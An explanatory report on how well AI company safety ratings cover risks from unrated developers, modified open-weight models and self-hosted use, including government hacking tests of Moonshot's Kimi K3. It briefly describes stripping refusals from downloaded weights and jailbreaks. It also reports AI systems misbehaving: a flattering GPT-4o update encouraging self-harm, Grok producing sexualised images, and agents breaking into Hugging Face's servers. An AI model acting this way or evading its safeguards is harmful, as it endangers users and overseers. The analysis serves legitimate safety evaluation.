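# Can safety ratings of major AI developers capture risks from smaller developers and open models?

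## What does a company safety rating grade, and where else can harmful outputs come from?

A company safety rating is a published grade or score of an AI developer's safety practices. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for example, has outside experts give letter grades to nine leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The experts mostly examine how each company behaves, including whether it tests its models for dangerous abilities, whether it has published a plan for severe risks, and how it treats employees who raise concerns. But harm reaches people through outputs, such as a fraudulent email, malware or a sexual image of a real person made without their consent. Several steps lie between the company and the output, and someone other than the graded company may control many of them.

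### The path from developer to user

A developer trains an AI model by having a computer adjust billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, until the model gets better at its task, such as predicting the next word of a text. The finished weights hold what the model has learned, so anyone with the weights file and powerful enough hardware can run the model.

The developer then decides who gets that file. Users can reach a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, only through services its developer controls or licenses. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek's R1. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, makes finer distinctions. Some developers offer only a finished application, some let other companies' software send requests to the model, and some let customers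 retrain a copy on the developer's own servers. A few publish the training code and data along with the weights. Most models called "open source" are less open than this, because their developers withhold the data. Withholding the data has limited bearing on misuse, because access to the weights is what allows someone to repurpose a model, as *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out.

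Safeguards are measures against misuse, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, filters, monitoring and account bans. The developer of a closed model can apply all of them. Each user request goes to a server that the developer runs or licenses, where filters can screen the request before it reaches the model and the answer before it reaches the user. The developer can also keep a log and suspend the account. A company that builds an application on the model can add its own checks, but it cannot switch off the ones on the server without the developer's consent.

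An open-weight model takes a longer route to users. *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, 2024) maps this route, following a workshop that the nonprofit Partnership on AI ran with the software platform GitHub. The weights usually go first to a model hub, a website such as Hugging Face where people publish and download models. A hub can set rules about what it carries and take models down. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that Hugging Face had removed a model marketed for cyberattacks, while many others without safeguards stayed up. Removal deters casual users but doesn't affect copies that people have already stored or posted elsewhere.

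The weights may pass from the hub to an adapter, a person or firm that changes the model, often by fine-tuning it (training it further on new examples). The result is a modified model, an altered copy of an open-weight model that someone other than the original developer publishes or uses. Many modified models are useful, such as Meditron, a version of Meta's Llama for medicine. An adapter can strengthen the safeguards, keep them, weaken them by accident or remove them on purpose, and can then upload the new version to a hub, where the process can repeat. Information about the model tends to get lost along the way. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a new template for the documents that accompany models, based on the assumption that documentation will go missing or out of date as successive parties re-release a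 model.

A host runs the model on its servers and gives others access. Because requests pass through its machines, it can filter, log and ban, much as the developer of a closed model can. An open-weight model behind a careful host could therefore be about as well guarded as a closed one. Application developers can add checks suited to their product, and social networks can limit how far an output spreads. Srikumar and colleagues use the example of sexual images made without consent. Each party can take a step against them that the others cannot. The original developer can screen such material out of the training data, adapters can build in content filters, hosts can refuse models tailored to making the images, applications can give users a way to report abuse, and social networks can take the images down.

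A user can also skip most of the route by self-hosting, which means running the model on hardware the user controls, where the developer cannot see or stop its use. The user is then both host and application developer, and decides which safeguards to install outside the weights, if any.

Most of what the index measures is at the beginning of this path. Its 37 indicators largely concern what a developer does internally and says publicly, although four report how the company's flagship model scores on standard safety tests. One indicator, on protecting safeguards from fine-tuning, also covers how a model is released. It distinguishes companies that let customers fine-tune a model on company servers, with the filters still running, from companies that hand over the full weights. Another, on user privacy, considers whether people can run a company's best model privately, which requires the weights.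 Publishing a leading model's weights therefore counts against a company on the fine-tuning indicator but in its favour on the privacy one. The index does not grade hubs, adapters or independent hosts separately.

### What a download contains

Filters, monitoring, bans and withdrawal are developer-side controls that work only when users reach the model through the developer. A filter is a separate program on a server, a ban is an entry in a list of accounts, and withdrawal means the developer stops serving the model. None of these is part of the weights file, so a person who downloads it does not receive them.

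After the main training, developers usually train a model further on examples of how to respond to harmful requests. This changes the weights, so anyone who copies them also copies the tendency to refuse. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), safety training is the only mitigation that still applies after release. This claim is somewhat more credible because one of the two organisations behind the framework, the Chinese company Z.ai, publishes open-weight models itself and has no obvious interest in exaggerating the difficulty of safeguarding them. The framework also includes a qualification. If a developer removes hazardous material from the training data, the model may never learn it, and that gap in its knowledge also remains after release.

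Some developers publish a filter alongside the weights, but anyone holding the weights can trivially disable it, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* still recommends such filters to guard against accidental harm and unsophisticated misuse, and as a starting point for firms building products.

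The access that lets a hospital fine-tune a downloaded model on medical notes also lets someone train away the model's refusals or remove them with a technique called abliteration. Users can sometimes get past a closed model's refusals too, with a cleverly worded request, or "jailbreak", but the developer can respond if it finds misuse. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* gives the example of Anthropic, which found people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, banned and reported the accounts, and used what it had learned to improve its safeguards. If the same people had been running a downloaded model on their own machines, there would have been no accounts to ban, and quite possibly nobody would have noticed.

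Closed and open-weight models also differ in whether their developers can withdraw them. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues observe that OpenAI permanently gave up this option for gpt-oss-120b when it later released the model's weights. A developer can publish a corrected version of an open-weight model, but it cannot make anyone switch to it.

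A closed model would also lose its developer-side controls if someone stole its weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no publicly confirmed case of such theft as of December 2025. Company ratings don't help much in judging how likely it is, because companies rarely disclose what they spend on protecting weights, and the Future of Life Institute lists this spending among the practices it cannot assess.

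### Four sources outside the ratings

The simplest case is unrated developers, the makers of AI models that a given rating does not cover. Their decisions matter because no common standard governs when a developer may publish weights, so restraint by the graded companies does not bind anyone else. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can openly release a model after minimal evaluation even if another would consider it too dangerous to release that way.

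The original developer of a modified model may well have a grade, but the grade describes what that developer did before someone else changed the model. If someone uses an adapter to remove the refusals from a Llama model, Meta's safety tests no longer describe the model in use. It is also unclear whether the developer who published the weights or the person who altered them should be responsible for the result.

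Self-hosted use is defined by where a model runs, regardless of who made it or whether anyone has altered it. Most of it is probably innocent. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), which looks at an online forum for people who run models at home, describes users who want to work offline, keep sensitive data on their own machines and avoid updates that silently change how a model behaves. Businesses self-host too, and Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports a warning from Microsoft and NVIDIA that these organisations may have to supply the controls a provider would otherwise run. A bank may do that competently and a fraudster will not do it, but outsiders cannot easily tell them apart because neither leaves a record with the developer.

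The source of some harmful outputs is unknown, because a fake video or a piece of malicious code generally turns up without a label. Attribution means establishing which model, developer or user produced it. A company that runs a model on its own machines can add a watermark to the outputs, a hidden pattern that software can detect, but someone running the weights locally can leave it out. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists tools for tracing harmful models and their actions as a priority, which suggests that the existing tools are not good enough. Without attribution, a harmful output cannot affect any company's grade, even if it came from a graded company.

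These four sources overlap. Suppose a small firm with no rating fine-tunes a model from a graded company, a customer runs the result on a private server, and an image it generated appears anonymously on a social network. That image belongs under all four headings, so adding up separate estimates for each source would overstate the total. The four sources also don't account for all harm. xAI has a grade and keeps its leading models closed, yet in January 2026 its chatbot Grok was generating thousands of sexualised images an hour on the social network X.

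### Company conduct and total harm

Whether a company behaves responsibly depends on its choices, given what it knew and could control. To estimate how much harm AI as a whole may cause, we have to consider all models and all their users, and subtract the harm that defenders prevent. People often mistake a judgment of a company's behavior for an estimate of this overall harm.

In a short summary, the Future of Life Institute (2026) says its AI Safety Index aims to make companies' safety practices visible and comparable, so that concern for reputation pushes them towards higher standards. According to the full report, the section on current harms probably understates the true extent of harm because it relies on standard tests and documented incidents. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* concludes that the scores help buyers compare how vendors govern themselves but do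 not certify how safely any particular model performs.

A developer's conduct is an imperfect guide to the total harm its models cause. A developer might test an open-weight model carefully and publish it for good reasons, and a stranger might still use it for fraud a year later. Another might earn a failing grade but have too few users, or too weak a model, to do much damage. Tse and colleagues name four things that together determine the danger from a release: where people deploy the model, who might misuse it, what it can do once somebody has modified it, and how well society can withstand the harm. A developer has considerable influence over what a modified model can do, but fairly little over the other three. In their account, a model that is tolerable in a society with strong defences can be intolerable in one without them.

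Open weights also strengthen some of those defences. After OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in 2026, the company's staff tried to investigate with leading closed models, but the models' safeguards blocked them because the work resembled an attack. CBS News reports that they used open-weight models instead. Any estimate of total harm has to subtract the harm prevented in cases like this one, and the amount is disputed. More than 70 companies, including Google and Microsoft, argued in a July letter that open models broaden defensive capability. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that open weights seemed at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop.

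One common way to judge a release is by its marginal risk, the risk that the model adds beyond what people could already do with other models and tools. If equally capable models are already available for download, another may add almost nothing, and a developer who checks this before publishing has acted sensibly. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in risk can add up to a large one over successive releases. Each developer could therefore deserve a good grade for its own decision while the total risk kept rising.

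## How do the main ratings choose companies and reach their grades?

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is the broadest of the main company ratings, and the institute publishes enough of its method for an outsider to trace most of the steps from evidence to letter grade. The other ratings are narrower. SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, scores companies' written safety policies. A team of university researchers scores how much companies disclose, and one researcher runs a scorecard of their efforts to prevent catastrophes. A company can do well on one rating and badly on another because they measure different things.

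### How nine companies got onto the index

The Future of Life Institute presents the index as an assessment of how responsibly the world's leading AI companies develop and deploy advanced systems. For the Summer 2026 edition, it looked for companies that had released the most capable models then available. It also considered companies that had done so in the past and were still investing in new frontier models, those among the most capable at a given time. Its staff used an April 11, 2026 snapshot of Arena, a public leaderboard where users vote on which model gave the better answer, and historical data on how long each company had stayed near the top.

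The Institute also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. It chose Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, the Chinese companies Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai, and the French company Mistral. Mistral had no grade in the previous edition and is the only European company, so the regional rule may be why it was included.

The Institute made an exception for DeepSeek, which had no model in the top ten at the time of selection. It kept the company for one more edition because of the company's sustained investment in research aimed at superintelligence. DeepSeek released its V4 model after the cut-off.

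Leaving out small developers is consistent with an index of leading companies. But its selection rule is based on the capability of a company's models, its investment and its location. The rule does not include how many people use a developer's models or how often people use them for harmful purposes.

### From evidence to a letter

The index groups its 37 indicators into six domains. Risk assessment (six indicators) covers how a company tests its flagship models for dangerous abilities and whether outsiders check the results. Current harms (nine) includes four safety benchmarks, or standard tests, along with topics such as watermarking, privacy and military use. Safety frameworks (four) covers the company's published policy on severe risks. Existential safety (four) covers its plans for controlling future systems that could match or exceed human abilities. Governance and accountability (four)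 covers legal structure and the treatment of whistleblowers. Information sharing (ten) ranges from the standing instructions a company gives its model to its lobbying on safety laws.

Thirty-five of the indicators come from the previous edition, which makes it easier to compare a company's grades over time. The two new ones cover military use and companies' responses to serious incidents. A few indicators measure a company's position on an issue more than its safety practices. One is whether the company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. Readers who oppose such a ban may want to discount that indicator.

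Most of the evidence comes from public sources, such as research papers, company policies, benchmark results, news reports and the documents companies publish alongside their models. On April 20 the Future of Life Institute also sent the companies a 35-question survey on subjects including whistleblowing and outside testing before release. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. Evidence collection closed on June 3, 2026, so the grades don't reflect anything companies did later.

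Staff compile their findings on each company for each indicator into grading sheets, which also summarise relevant laws. The sheets cover Chinese laws because Chinese developers make few voluntary safety commitments, which the Institute suggests may partly reflect what their regulators expect of them. The reviewers then decide how much credit a company deserves for working under those laws. This seems to have helped Z.ai, whose grade, according to the Institute, largely reflects its regulatory environment.

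Seven outside experts then grade the companies. They include Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley; Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing; and Sneha Revanur, the founder of the youth advocacy group Encode. Each reviewer gives every company a letter grade in only the domains that match their expertise. The grading scales describe absolute standards, so the panel could fail all nine companies or give them all an A.

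Indicators within a domain have no fixed weights, so reviewers decide for themselves how much each one counts. This matters most when the evidence is mixed. For example, reviewers thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. It got a D+ for governance. Reviewers also disagreed about how to treat missing evidence. Some found little to evaluate for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that there were no reports of retaliation against whistleblowers. All three got an F.

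The Institute averages the reviewers' grades to score each domain, then averages the six domain scores to get the overall score. Each domain therefore counts for a sixth, however many indicators it has. If reviewers weighed the indicators within a domain equally, one existential safety indicator would make up 1/24 of the overall score and one information sharing indicator 1/60. The four safety benchmarks, which measure a model's behavior most directly, would together make up about 7%.

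### The scores, and how to recompute one

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
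| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The letters stand for numbers on the scale that American universities use for grade averages. An A+ is worth 4.3, an A 4.0, an A- 3.7, a B+ 3.3, and so on down to 0.7 for a D- and 0 for an F. Anthropic's six letters, from left to right, are worth 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3. Their average is 2.55, but the published score is 2.66.

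Rounding explains the difference. A domain score is an average of several reviewers' grades, so it usually falls between two letters, and the Future of Life Institute appears to print the lower one. For example, an average of 2.6 becomes a C+, which is worth 2.3, so a score calculated from the letter is 0.3 too low. The overall score evidently comes from the domain scores before rounding. If so, Anthropic's domain scores are on average 0.11 higher than the values of its letter grades. Calculating the overall score from the letters gives a result below the published score for all nine companies, as we'd expect if the rounding always goes down.

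Rounding also affects the headline grades. Anthropic's 2.66 is much closer to a B- than to a C+. xAI's 0.65 and DeepSeek's 0.47 are closer to a D- than to an F, so if the Institute rounded to the nearest letter, only Mistral would get an F. Rounding also hides differences near the bottom, because an F covers everything from 0 to just under 0.7. By letter grade, Alibaba Cloud ranks above Z.ai, but Z.ai's published score is 0.01 higher. That difference is too small to rank them meaningfully.

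 The Institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how far the reviewers disagreed, and one changed grade could reverse the order.

The larger gaps are more informative because they reflect clear differences in what companies have done. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral have no published safety framework. Only Anthropic and OpenAI publish a whistleblowing policy. Some weaknesses are industry-wide. For the flagship models in this edition, no company ran human uplift trials, which are experiments on how much AI helps people cause harm.

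### What the reviewers could not see

Companies control most of the evidence. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that this makes it difficult to tell a company that does little about safety from one that does more but publishes little. The five companies that answered the survey hold the top five places. Companies that take safety seriously may be more willing to answer, but answering also gives reviewers more evidence to credit, and taking part in the survey is one of the 37 indicators.

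The Institute also cannot check individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, whether its conclusions hold more generally, or whether the company softened or withheld bad results. They propose independent auditors with access to confidential records and staff, much like financial auditors. The paper's many contributors include Robert Trager, who is on the index's review panel, and two of the researchers behind SaferAI's ratings.

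The Institute says standard tests do not capture some current harms well, including psychosis and self-harm associated with AI, wrongful deaths, concentration of power, and damage to education and the environment. Reviewers partly accounted for this by treating a pass on the benchmarks as basic functionality. They gave some companies lower grades because of documented harms, even though those companies' models had tested well.

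The grades also depend on the panel's views. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the Institute has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several reviewers share its concerns. A less concerned panel might have given higher grades overall, but it is less clear that the order would have changed. The choice of domains does reflect the Institute's priorities. Existential safety makes up a sixth of the score, although the Institute itself says that leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address it. Mistral raised a different objection, telling Axios that the Institute's approach penalises open-source developers.

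### SaferAI's scores for written commitments

A frontier AI safety framework is a company's policy for identifying, assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. It may specify, for example, which test results would lead the company to delay a release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores these documents for SaferAI. The scores are meant to measure what companies have committed to in writing, and they exclude research papers, test reports and internal practices.

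SaferAI's ratings cover the twelve companies that published a framework as they had promised around the 2024 AI summit in Seoul: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) had made the promise but not kept it, and Alibaba and DeepSeek had not made it, so none of these four has a score. A company can therefore avoid a bad result from SaferAI by publishing nothing, whereas a missing framework lowers its grade on the AI Safety Index.

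The 65 criteria adapt risk management practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They fall into four groups, each worth a quarter of the total: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. One criterion is whether the company has stated the maximum risk it will accept in each area, such as a number of deaths for biological risks or an amount of economic damage for cyberattacks. A framework scores 10% on a criterion it barely mentions and 75% on one it covers in substantial detail with minor gaps. Firm wording such as "we will" scores higher than "we may consider".

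Two researchers scored the frameworks and two others reviewed the scores. Stelling and colleagues published their reasoning and relevant quotations from the company's framework for each of the 780 scores (65 criteria for twelve companies). Readers can therefore dispute a particular score, which they cannot do with the AI Safety Index because the grades behind it are confidential.

Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, which is the average of its scores for identifying risks (26%), analysing them (21%), treating them (41%) and governance (49%). OpenAI followed with 33%, G42 with 24%, Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores are low partly because the standard is deliberately ambitious, and AI companies are compared with industries that have had decades to develop their practices.

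The researchers calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best existing commitments, matching the highest score any company had earned on each criterion. Using the normal weights, the result was 54%, three times the median. (The paper's abstract gives 51% because it uses a lower figure for risk analysis than the full results do.) The gap was widest for governance, where the best existing commitments would earn 75% and the median company earned 20%. The median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was zero.

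Each of the commitments behind the 54% figure was made by at least one company, but that doesn't show that a single company could easily adopt them all. Some problems would remain even if one did. For instance, no company scored above 10% on finding kinds of risk that nobody has yet identified, so there was no good example to copy.

A company can also score well despite poor practice. xAI released its Grok 4 model without the accompanying safety document, although it had committed in its framework to share test results. A company can earn credit for setting a danger threshold, even one too high to be useful. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge both problems and disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write the framework that came third.

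The scores also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's 34% is for a policy from May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised Anthropic for backing away from its earlier commitment to pause unilaterally, and the score does not reflect that change. SaferAI also maintains an online ranking, which the Institute says was last updated in July 2026.

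### Transparency and catastrophic risk

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores companies on how much they disclose about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run. The latest edition, from December 2025, has 100 indicators on subjects such as training data, the model itself and its effects after release. The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM got 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for last with 14. The average fell 17 points in a year, but the researchers also made several indicators harder to satisfy, so companies did not necessarily become that much more secretive.

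Selection for this index depends partly on cooperation. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Only 30% of those contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% in 2024. For six others, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, the researchers collected the information themselves with help from an AI agent.

The index is designed to measure transparency, so a high score does not mean that a company's models are safe. In principle, a company could earn points by fully describing its weak safeguards. Disclosure still helps anyone assessing safety, because the other ratings rely heavily on public information. The five open-weight developers scored higher on average than the eight closed ones, but three of them, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, were in the bottom half.

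Zach Stein-Perlman's scorecard covers what leading companies do to avert catastrophic risks. In AI Lab Watch's *i made a new safety scorecard*, Stein-Perlman says he rebuilt it from scratch and that readers can click on a score to see the information behind it. The Future of Life Institute says the scorecard was last updated in September 2025, which makes it considerably older than the summer index.

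In the discussion under *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman also wrote of not feeling great about the scores and seeing the site mostly as a collection of information, but defended the scores as better than any existing substitute. One commenter asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean. The same question applies to SaferAI's percentages. SaferAI's 34% for Anthropic is a weighted score for the contents of a document, not the share of risk that the company has removed.

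### Why the ratings disagree

How Meta compares with Google DeepMind depends heavily on the evidence a rating counts. SaferAI gives Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch gives Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. The AI Safety Index gives Meta 1.32 and Google DeepMind 2.01. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework has more explicit commitments on modelling threats and monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind's relies more on discretionary wording. AI Lab Watch and the AI Safety Index also count evidence outside the framework, such as safety research.

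The ratings are not fully independent. For its safety frameworks domain, the Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on its evidence, though the Institute's own panel assigns the grades. That panel gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-, whereas SaferAI had rated Meta higher. The difference could be because companies had since updated their frameworks or because the panel was free to weigh the indicators differently. The Institute also uses AI Lab Watch's list of safety research as evidence on existential safety. Agreement between these ratings is therefore weaker confirmation than if each had gathered its evidence separately.

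Different selection rules also limit how far we can compare the ratings. The AI Safety Index, SaferAI's paper and the transparency index together cover 20 companies, but only Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI appear in all three. IBM's models are by far the best documented according to the transparency index, but neither of the other two ratings grades IBM.

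## Which capable developers and models do the ratings miss?

The AI Safety Index, SaferAI's paper and the Stanford transparency index all leave out Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models. On July 16, 2026, nine days after the Summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index came out, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which outperformed every earlier open-weight model in hacking tests run by the British and American governments. The timing only partly explains Moonshot's absence from the index, because the company already had capable models when the Future of Life Institute was choosing which companies to grade.

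### Where Moonshot stood in April

*ArenaAI global ranking of top 40 AI language models* (2026), compiled by the Japanese bank MUFG, reproduces the Arena leaderboard from three days before the snapshot the Institute used. The table shows each company's best position.

| Company | Best-placed model | Rank on April 8, 2026 | Graded in Summer 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 (Thinking) | 1 | Yes |
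| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3 | Yes |
| xAI | Grok 4.20 Beta1 | 4 | Yes |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT 5.4 High | 6 | Yes |
| Z.ai | GLM 5.1 | 14 | Yes |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.5 Max Preview | 15 | Yes |
| ByteDance | Dola Seed 2.0 Pro | 18 | No |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 (Thinking) | 25 | No |
| Baidu | Ernie 5.0 | 28 | No |
| Xiaomi | MiMo v2 Pro | 35 | No |
| Meituan | LongCat Flash Chat | 36 | No |
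| Meta, DeepSeek, Mistral | None in the top 40 | – | Yes |

Moonshot was eighth among companies. If the Institute had graded the nine companies with the best models, it would have included Moonshot, ByteDance and Baidu and left out Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral. But its rule also admits past leaders that keep investing. This helps Meta and DeepSeek, which were second and tenth in April 2025, according to the older top-ten lists that MUFG gives. None of Moonshot's Kimi models appears in those lists, so leaving Moonshot out was consistent with the rule. Baidu's omission is harder to explain, since a version of Ernie 5.0 ranked eighth as recently as January 2026.

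Moonshot ranked higher on other measures than it did with Arena's voters. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, in November 2025 and found it to be the most capable model from any Chinese developer at the time of its release, although it trailed the leading American ones. On CVE-Bench, a test of hacking ability, it scored 50.5%, compared with 36.7% for DeepSeek V3.1 and 65.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5. On a second hacking test, Cybench, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V3.1 both scored 40%.

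Moonshot released K2 Thinking on November 6. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *AI Safety*, the Winter 2025 edition of the index reflects nothing released after November 8, so the Institute could hardly have reacted in time. That edition graded eight companies, three of them Chinese (Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud). By the following April, however, CAISI's result had been public for four months.

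It is unclear how much Moonshot's omission mattered in 2025. A month after its release, people had downloaded K2 Thinking from Hugging Face only a tenth as often as DeepSeek's R1 at the same age, and less than a twentieth as often as OpenAI's gpt-oss. Those counts leave out people who used the model through Moonshot's app or other hosts, but they suggest that a rating designed around public exposure would have had better candidates than Moonshot at that point.

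Moonshot does appear in the European Open Source AI Index, which records how much of each model its developer has made public. The entry for Kimi K2.5 lists the finished model's weights as available on Hugging Face and the training code as unpublished. This helps people who want to study or rebuild the model, but the entry does not cover whether Moonshot tests for dangerous abilities or what it would do if it found them.

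The Future of Life Institute says it plans to add companies and regions as the frontier changes.

### What two governments found in Kimi K3

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and came much closer to the leading models than its predecessors did. In his newsletter Import AI (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote that it matched or trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the tests that the large closed developers use. He also suspected that Moonshot had tuned the model to those tests, making it somewhat worse elsewhere. Clark works for a competitor, but the results of the government hacking tests fit his suspicion fairly well.

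CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran those tests together while the model was available only through a hosted service. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports two main experiments.

The first used ExploitBench, a set of 41 real vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a known vulnerability and tries to write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of it. Partial progress earns credit. TechInformed counts 16 graded abilities, from reaching the faulty code to "arbitrary code execution", where the attacker can run any program on the target machine.

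In the second experiment, the model attacked a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, starting with reconnaissance, then stealing passwords, moving between machines and finally copying out data. The agencies estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours. They gave the model initial access to the network and ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes).

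| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Tasks reaching arbitrary code execution, of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack, of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

In June, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was the strongest open-weight model for hacking. In *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, The Decoder reads the 76% average and GLM-5.2's zero off the agencies' charts. Shen (2026) points out in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the American models are unnamed.

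Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench by getting part of the way on many tasks, but it never gained full control. In the network experiment, it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. The agencies concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once someone directs it and gives it a way in. One success in ten is weak evidence about reliability, since the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from less than 1% to about 45%. The best closed models succeeded six and seven times out of ten. All of these rates would probably be lower against a company with a security team, because the test network had a deliberate path for the attacker, no defenders, and no penalty for setting off alarms.

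Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting either kind of attack. The agencies switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure the most those models could do, but the public uses them with the safeguards on. The table therefore compares the models' capabilities, and the difference in what an ordinary user could get from them is likely smaller. Kimi K3 might even be more helpful with requests that the American companies' filters reliably block.

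The agencies called the results preliminary. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, they ran only some of their hacking tests, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone. They did not report on biological or chemical risks, or on whether the model deceives its users.

Moonshot has since published the weights. According to TechInformed, the licence lets anyone use, modify and distribute the model, although some businesses that sell access to it need a separate agreement. The model's size is a bigger practical obstacle, because even at four bits per parameter the weights take up about 1.4 terabytes, far more than a home computer's memory. Anyone with enough money can still rent servers with enough memory.

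Kimi K3 nearly matches the leading models on general tests but does much worse at writing exploits, so a developer's place on a general leaderboard is a poor guide to how dangerous its models are in a particular field. The Decoder suggests an explanation based on an accusation by Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would contain few examples of exploit writing. If so, a graded company's safeguards limited what an ungraded competitor's model could do. But even if the accusation is true, it may not explain the gap, since writing exploits for a modern browser is difficult and Moonshot may have trained for it less.

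Moonshot later limited one of those dangers itself. In October 2026 it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had removed hacking-related data from the model's training. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the model scored 81.0% on the company's own hacking test, while a similar version trained without the precautions scored 90.5%. Kimi K3.1 Pro still did better than its predecessor, so publishing its weights would give the public a stronger hacking tool than before, though a weaker one than Moonshot could have built.

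Moonshot says it aims to avoid releasing weights that would advance the absolute frontier of hacking ability. The word "absolute" makes this a fairly loose standard, because a model could be much better at hacking than any other downloadable model and still meet it, as long as some closed model was better. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, nevertheless calls the company's account frank and unusual for a product launch. Moonshot has no grade, but a company rating could credit it for measuring the danger before release and criticise the standard it chose.

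### Models released after the cut-off

A twice-yearly index is already out of date when it appears. The Summer 2026 edition, which Axios covered on July 7, came out 87 days after the Arena snapshot and 34 days after the Institute stopped collecting evidence.

Several important models arrived during or just after this period. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* shows that DeepSeek's V4 joined the rankings on April 23, twelve days after the snapshot. GLM-5.2 joined on June 16, nearly two weeks after evidence collection ended. The index therefore did not consider the open-weight model that was strongest at hacking when the index was published. Moonshot released a stronger one nine days after publication.

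Despite these delays, readers could still look up how DeepSeek and Z.ai had behaved with earlier models, because both developers were already in the index. The next edition can also take their newer models into account. The index had no such record for Kimi K3's developer. Creating one would have required a later selection date or a different selection rule, and a later cut-off for evidence would not have been enough.

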